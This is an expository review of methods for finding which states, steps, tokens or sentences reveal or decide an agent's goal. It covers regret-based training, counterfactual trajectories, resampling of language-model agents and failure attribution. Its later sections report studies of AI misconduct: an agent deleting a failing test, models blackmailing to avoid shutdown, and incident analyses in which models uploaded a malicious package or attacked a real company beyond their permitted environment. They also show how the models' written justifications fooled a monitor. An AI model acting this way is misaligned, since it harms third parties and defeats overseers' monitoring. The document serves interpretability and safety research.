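Brown and colleagues also prove a result showing that a decision can reveal an agent's goal even when the options differ very little in value. Suppose the human's rewards run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and a particular state is worth 0.6. The tester builds an environment in which the agent can either stay in that state forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. An agent that shares the human's reward will stay if p is 0.55 and gamble if p is 0.65. If an agent with the same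 best and worst states as the human makes both choices, its reward for the particular state must be between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale.

The tester needs only two environments to check every state, one with the odds slightly too low everywhere and one with them slightly too high. Under the human's reward function, staying and gambling are almost equally good in both, so the Q-ranges are tiny. A list of critical states would rank these decisions near the bottom, although together they are enough to identify the agent's reward function almost completely. The proof assumes that the agent acts perfectly on some fixed reward function and that the tester can build any environment, which is unrealistic for a trained driving agent. But it shows that the highest-stakes decisions may not reveal the most about an agent's goal.

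### Searching for situations with high regret

Regret can also help developers find revealing situations they have not thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose training levels. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the intended one. In CoinRun, most levels with the coin away from the wall would qualify.

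Ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may never correct such a small loss. If every level is distinguishing after deployment, the same agent could lose almost all of the available return.

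Now suppose training continues until the agent's regret is at most 0.01 even in the worst possible level. Its average regret is then at most 0.01 no matter how often each level occurs. This is the core of the researchers' proof that minimizing worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization.

A program searches for levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on those. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of its training levels. With regret-based training, 1% was enough to prevent this.

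The method was less successful in a maze with keys and chests, where only opening chests earned reward. During training, most levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. The program estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level, minus its current average. But an agent that collected unnecessary keys rarely achieved a high return by luck, so its estimated regret was small. One of the regret-based methods then did worse than ordinary training.

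This is the same problem as in the pedestrian example, because the agent was judged by a standard drawn from its own experience. When the researchers instead calculated the best possible return exactly, agents trained with their strongest method learned the intended goal in all three test environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one. Exact calculation is feasible in small mazes but not in most realistic tasks. The approach also depends on the reward being reliable in unusual situations, which designers may have thought about least.

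Abdel Sadek and colleagues used high-regret levels to train agents, not to explain them to people. The same levels might also make good summaries, because they expose agents that pursue the wrong goal.

### Watching an agent in unfamiliar places

A developer who has no way to estimate regret can put the agent in unfamiliar states and watch what it does. Frost and colleagues did this with counterfactual trajectories, which are runs that show what an agent would do in states it does not normally reach. They let the agent act in its training environment and paused it at a random moment. A separate exploration policy then took over for a fixed number of steps and moved the agent somewhere new. The original agent then resumed control, and the researchers recorded its behavior.

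The exploring policy uses ordinary moves, so the agent could in principle reach every starting point by itself. This is an advantage over generated images, which may show impossible situations. The four-room experiment used an exploring policy written by hand for a very simple map, and a learned one might cover a complex environment less well.

Exploration can expose a wrong goal only if the training environment contains a state where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. If there is a red fire station in the delivery car's training town, an exploring policy could drive the car to that street and hand back control. The recording would then show whether the car parks outside. Exploration would not help in CoinRun, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. The developer would have to move the coin, and to think of doing that, they would have to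 suspect that its position matters.

Brown and Young (2026) made such changes systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. Training had never taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices revealed preferences that the training reward had not determined.

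To see whether the preferences were consistent, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that

probability of choosing object 1 over object 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score 1 − score 2)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so a developer can learn roughly what such an agent prefers by watching its choices, without using the critic.

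Agents also often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Developers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Both experiments used simple mazes in which the researchers knew what to vary, and the features that might matter on a real road are much harder to list.

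### Explaining a learned reward

Some agents train on a reward that another program has inferred from human behavior or feedback. If that reward is wrong, the agent could learn it perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such rewards by showing two short runs that start in the same state, along with the average reward for each. For example, if a car earns an average of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

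Their algorithm scores possible pairs of runs on six criteria, including how much the two rewards differ and how critical the starting state is, as measured by the policy's entropy. To find out which criteria made the pairs informative, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 pairs and tested how well it could predict the learned reward for new runs. The difference in reward mattered most, while the criticality of the starting state had a moderate effect. This makes sense because a decision may be critical for reasons that appear only after a short pair of runs has ended.

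The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so the pairs left much of the reward unexplained. The experiment used one learned reward in one grid world and no human participants. People may need different explanations than the network, which can compare 46 features of each run at once. Even a perfect explanation of the reward would not show what the agent had learned from it, as the CoinRun agents demonstrate.

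### Whether people can identify an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

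The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. Each question asked them to choose one of the four goals, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. People also rated their confidence in each answer. The last column of the table combines the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | What it showed | Accuracy | Accuracy of confident answers |
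|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | What the agent did after a similar moment | 53.0% | 57% of 271 |
| Reward forecast | Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% of 180 |
| Action description | The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 28% of 220 |
| Saliency map | Parts of the screen that influenced the next action | 22.5% | 24% of 188 |

The two explanations of future outcomes worked better than the two explanations of the next action. This fits the idea that an agent's goal shows in where it ends up, since agents with different goals can easily make the same next move. But only the video gave better-than-chance results for all four goals. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. People identified that agent 50.5% of the time, while their accuracy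 for the other three goals was close to chance.

People were often overconfident. They were confident in more than half of their answers about the action descriptions, but only 28% of those answers were right, a slightly lower share than for the rest. People's ratings of how easy an explanation was to use were also a poor guide to its usefulness. They rated the reward forecasts as the hardest to use, although these produced the second-highest accuracy.

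Several details make the comparison harder to interpret. The most effective explanation was also the only video, so its format may have helped as much as its content. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. All four agents had learned from the rewards that defined the correct answers, so the study did not test whether people can recognize a goal that differs from the training reward. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, a reward forecast could be misleading for the same reason the critic was.

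The study varied the content of the explanations but not the method of selecting states, so it can't show whether high-value or decision-critical states are better for identifying a goal. A direct test would show people the same kind of video for every agent and change only the rule for choosing where each video starts. It could compare high-value states, decision-critical states and states where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, and include some agents that had learned the wrong goal.

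## Locating the deciding steps of language-model agents

The agents in most of these experiments choose from a few actions. A language-model agent writes text, some of which triggers actions such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Its next step could be almost anything, so a developer can't list the value of every available action. But the developer can save the text up to some point, have the model continue it many times, and count how often each outcome follows.

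### Text as a state

A language-model agent's state consists of its instructions, what it has written so far and the results its tools have returned. An action can be a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence of reasoning or a tool call. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for a model that receives a reward only at the end, with no discounting. The value of an unfinished text is then the average final reward over all the ways the model might continue it. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the value is the chance of success from that point, and an action's advantage is how much it changes that chance.

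A critic could in principle estimate these values without resampling, but in the same paper, critics trained by a standard method learned little more than each question's average success rate. On about 5,000 partial solutions to math problems, a small model's critic was off by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.164 when every partial solution was assigned its question's average. Developers who want to know which step mattered therefore usually have to run the continuations.

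An example in *CARL* shows a state where the next step matters a great deal. Two search agents had to name the spouse of the performer of "Hold On", a Rosanne Cash song. The first agent read that Cash and Rodney Crowell married in 1979 and answered "Rodney Crowell". The second searched again, found that Cash had married John Leventhal in 1995, and answered correctly. Suppose a developer resamples an agent's next step at this point and gets these invented figures:

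| Next step | How often the agent takes it | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change from before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | 40% | 90% | +54 points |
| Answer at once | 60% | 0% | −36 points |

Before the step, the chance of a right answer is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 0% = 36%. The Q-range is 0.9, so the state is highly critical. If the agent searches again, it reaches a state with a value of 0.9, but that state may not be critical, because the right name is now on the screen and nearly any next action will lead to the right answer.

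### How many steps matter in a search

*CARL* measured criticality at 294 states from 70 search tasks. At each state, it resampled one action and then had the agent continue by always writing its most likely next token, so that differences in the final reward came from the resampled action. The criticality score is the standard deviation of that reward. More than half of the states scored close to zero, and about 10% scored above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the highest possible score is 0.5, and a score above 0.4 means that each outcome occurs in more than 20% of the samples.

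States tended to be more critical when the agent was about to search or open a page than when it was about to summarize or answer. Early states also tended to matter more than late ones. These tasks had only about four states each, so the proportions may be very different for an agent that works for hours.

CARL avoids running so many continuations by using entropy as a substitute. It samples several possible next actions and averages how improbable their words were under the model. High-criticality states had significantly higher entropy (p = 0.002). The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71% of the time. This is useful for deciding where to use computing power, but a weak basis for telling a person which step decided the outcome. Entropy can also be high because the model has many ways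 to phrase the same search.

Huang and colleagues treated *low* entropy as a sign of a critical state, but they had trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly. CARL's score, like Spielberg and Azaria's weighted variance, is zero in any state where the agent always takes the same action.

Both measures therefore miss steps where the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that always answers "Rodney Crowell", for example, has no chance of success before or after the step, so the entropy and the criticality are both zero. The researchers acknowledge that their method works worse than ordinary training in such cases, but it still helped on average. With one model, it raised the average score for overlap with the correct answers from 57.0 to 58.4, while updating the model on 32 actions per question instead of 81. Choosing states at random instead of by entropy gave a score of 56.2.

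### Separating a choice from later luck

A state can also look critical when the next step makes no difference. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example from a tool-use test in which the tool the model needs becomes available only on the next turn. In one group of runs, the model chose to wait every time. The final reward still varied between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.477, entirely because of what happened later.

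They solve this with nested sampling. They sample several actions from the same text, then several continuations of each action, and compare the average reward for each action. If success follows every action half the time, the individual rewards vary a lot but the averages do not. This method divides the variance as Karino and colleagues did, except that it weights each action by how often the model takes it.

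Chen and colleagues call a state critical if it meets three conditions. The reward for the step must capture how the step affects success in the whole task. Some action must do better than a reference policy on average. And the average reward must differ between the actions the model takes. The second condition excludes important decisions that the model already gets right. This suits a developer choosing what to train, but a passenger deciding whether to trust a self-driving car also needs to see the emergencies it handles well.

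They tested the definition with Google's Gemma model on tasks where either a tool or a piece of information was missing until the next turn. For each kind of task, they trained the model once on the turn their method selected and once on the other turn.

| What was missing | Turn trained | Variance between actions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrived (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
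| Tool | Before it arrived | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Information | Before it arrived (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrived | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The result is clear for missing tools but much weaker for missing information, where the two trained versions differ by less than 3 points. Training a different model, Nemotron, on the turn *before* the missing tool arrived produced a gain of 4.4 points. The critical step therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

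### Tokens that change the outcome

Other researchers have looked for critical steps inside a single answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, introduces pivotal tokens, which sharply change the chance of a correct answer. In one example, GPT-4o started with a 31% chance of solving a math problem. The researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token of its answer to estimate how that chance changed. The word "negative" made success likely, and a later token that the model had only a 12% chance of writing put the solution at risk again. Many other improbable tokens made little difference.

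Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. For example, the model could clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying by each denominator in turn. Both are valid, but this model was more likely to reach the right answer with one than with the other. Similarly, an expert could safely drive a route on which another driver would lose control on a gravel shoulder.

The Phi-4 Technical Report describes a search for pivotal tokens that saves computing time by halving. The search compares the chance of success at the two ends of a passage, splits the passage if the chance has changed by more than a threshold, and repeats the process on each half. It can miss a pivotal token if a later token in the same passage cancels its effect.

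In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) look only for drops in the chance of success that are large compared with the sampling error. They object to an earlier method that flagged tokens after which the chance was already zero. In the driving example, that method would find the skid (D) and miss the mistake that led to it. To test their own method, they took wrong answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. On one set of problems, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it.

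A solution can recover from a cliff, and the cliff token need not be an error. In one solution, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. Neither drop came at the arithmetic mistake. The chance rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and checked its work. About a third of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token still ended in a correct answer.

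One finding is hard to accept as it stands. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of the cliffs came at tokens that the model was at least 99% certain to write. The chance of success before a token is an average over everything the model might write next, weighted by probability. If the model is 99% certain to write a token, the chance before it can be at most 1 percentage point higher than the chance after it. But a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 18 points. Unless the researchers sampled the continuations differently from the original text, most of these cliffs must be noise. They estimated each chance from 64 continuations. If the true chance were 50% both before and after a token, sampling error alone would produce a large enough drop about once in 300 tokens, and long solutions contain thousands of tokens.

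The same reasoning applies to longer steps, so resampling can miss a terrible step that the model nearly always takes. Finding it requires a better alternative from outside the model.

Sampling at every token also takes a lot of computation. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors to cover 230 problems with seven models, or about two and a half hours per model per problem.

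### Sentences that steer the reasoning

Sentences are fewer than tokens and easier for a person to read. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to ten hard math problems, each about 144 sentences long on average. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and kept those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from continuations that included the original sentence:

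importance = Σ p(answer) ln [p(answer) / q(answer)]

Here p is the probability of an answer without the sentence, q is its probability with the sentence, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the right answer has a 50% chance without the sentence and a 90% chance with it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.51.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important by this measure. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from the plan. When the model had to work out how many binary digits a five-digit hexadecimal number has, it started by allowing four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit. After that, it would almost always multiply five by four. Interrupting it before the multiplication would make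 that step look decisive, although the plan had already settled the result.

The researchers left out everything the model wrote past the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, because the answer was settled by then.

### Finding the mistake behind a failure

When an agent fails, its developers often want to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they take the earliest. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents, and three experts spent about 84 hours labeling them. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

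Unlike resampling, this definition assumes that everything after the corrected step also goes right. Suppose an agent makes a poor search early on and misreads a table later. If correcting the search raises its chance of success from 5% to 10%, while correcting the misreading raises it to 70%, resampling identifies the misreading as the deciding step. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the search could be the decisive error, because correcting it and everything that follows leads to success. One advantage of their definition is that it can catch mistakes the agent always makes, because the correction can come from outside the agent.

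The best of the three automated methods tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On a mature, hand-built team of agents, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. These results are from May 2025, and today's models are much stronger. But *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes models' performance on this task as poor, and examines whether models encode the right step internally without reporting it. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse as the record gets longer.

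High scores on newer tests may not show that a model can locate errors either. Some tests insert an error into a run and ask a model to find it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set of runs, the agent had left no reasoning after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Across the tests in the audit, rules that never compared one step with another did as well as GPT-4.1 or better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always choosing the first or last step.

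Reading a record also makes it easy to confuse a mistake with its symptoms. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the step where a problem becomes visible may only be a consequence of an earlier error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) estimates a reward for every step and picks the step with the lowest one, much as a developer might look for the most negative advantage. This method does not rely on a model's reading of the record.

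### Steps that cause misconduct and steps that reveal it

The same methods can help explain misconduct if the developer measures the chance of a harmful outcome instead of the chance of success. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, and it ends up deleting a test that fails. Resampling might give these results, which are invented:

| Step | Chance of deletion before | Chance of deletion after |
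|---|---|---|
| Reads the error message | 10% | 10% |
| Plans to delete the failing test | 10% | 70% |
| Writes that nobody will miss the test | 70% | 70% |
| Deletes the test | 70% | 100% |

The third step looks the most incriminating, but the plan before it makes the deletion likely, and the third step doesn't affect what the agent does. It is useful to a monitor because it reveals what the agent is about to do. A developer who trained the model to stop writing such remarks might remove the warning without changing the behavior.

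In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a test scenario where models blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to avoid being shut down. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Models often repeat an idea after the sentence that first expressed it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the run.

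Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a 50% chance by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The paper concludes that the statements about survival were mostly justifications after the fact.

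The experiment shows that *writing down* the motive had little effect, but it does not rule out self-preservation as a motive. The scenario that prompts the blackmail is still there after the sentences are removed, and a motive could influence the model's plan without the model stating it.

### One incident in detail

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) uses resampling to investigate real harm. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a fictional company's systems. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. It published the package around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed it. The run ended after 1,881 actions.

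A developer looking only for the harmful act would find it more than 1,300 actions after the plan. To locate the deciding step by resampling, they would define an outcome, such as publishing a malicious package outside the exercise, and estimate its probability from different points in the run. Sampling 100 continuations from every action would require about 188,000 in total, and the incidents Anthropic studied involved runs of 10 to 34 hours. A binary search would need only about 11 points and 1,100 continuations, provided that the probability rose fairly steadily. Each continuation would also need a convincing imitation of the internet, because the developer can't let the model attack real systems again.

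Anthropic ran a much smaller test, resampling five turns from each of two points: action 58, before any harmful action, and action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan. Another Claude model imitated the tools' responses. In some runs, the researchers edited the preceding text to add signs that the internet was real or that it was simulated.

At action 67, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. Its repeated statements that everything was simulated therefore look more like a justification for those actions than a cause of them. A stronger edit, in which a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, did change the model's behavior. It never uploaded the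 package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs. The model's beliefs seem to have affected its actions once the evidence was unambiguous.

The justifications can also mislead anyone who reads them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident. When shown the actions without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

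Anthropic also gave the text up to action 67 to other models and sampled one turn from each. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. Comparing Mythos 5 with a different model would expose a bad decision even if Mythos 5 made it every time, which resampling Mythos 5 alone would not do.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It acted against the company in about 69% of resampled runs. Adding a record showing that the company was an established business left the rate at 67%. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's decision depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real.

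A third case shows why a single run is poor evidence of which step decided the outcome. An internal research model was attacking an outside system when it recognized the name of a real company at action 1,238 and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. With a made-up company name, it never stopped. So the name mattered, but the model stopped in the original run mostly by luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

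### Many small steps

Sometimes the risk of harm builds gradually, with no single deciding step. In a run that ends in harm, the chance of harm rises from its starting value to 100%. If it starts at 10% and rises evenly over 900 steps, each step adds 0.1 percentage points. An estimate from 100 continuations has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points when the chance is near 50%, so no single step would stand out. To detect the rise, the developer would have to compare the chance of harm at steps hundreds apart.

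Macar and colleagues found a gradual effect of this kind in reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. They selected 40 solutions in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of each into a version of the question without the hint. Copying a few sentences made the model somewhat more likely to give the wrong answer, and the likelihood rose as they copied more, usually without a sudden jump. The hint seemed to influence many small choices, such as whether to write "Wait", which the model did 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

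Anthropic reports a similar effect for actions. It inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch near points where the model took harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the text, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Each turn made it more likely to continue, even if no single turn was decisive. Resampling from late in a run can therefore make an agent look more determined than it would be from a fresh start, because the text already contains its earlier misconduct.

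### Text the model would rarely write

Researchers often test a step by replacing it with a sentence of their own, but a model may respond differently to such a sentence than to its own words. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other runs had little effect. Then they sampled the model's next sentence many times and kept the samples that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior completely. The model seemed to ignore or quickly reverse text that did not fit what it had already written.

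A test with handwritten text could therefore lead a developer to dismiss a step that matters. It can also lead them to overestimate a step's importance. When Anthropic started the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped its attack in every run. This shows what the model would do if it reached that conclusion, but without the added statement, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs from the same point. Sampling the model's own sentences avoids both problems but can require many samples. If a model expresses doubt at a given point once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 1,000 samples to get one such sentence, and then many more continuations to see what follows from it.
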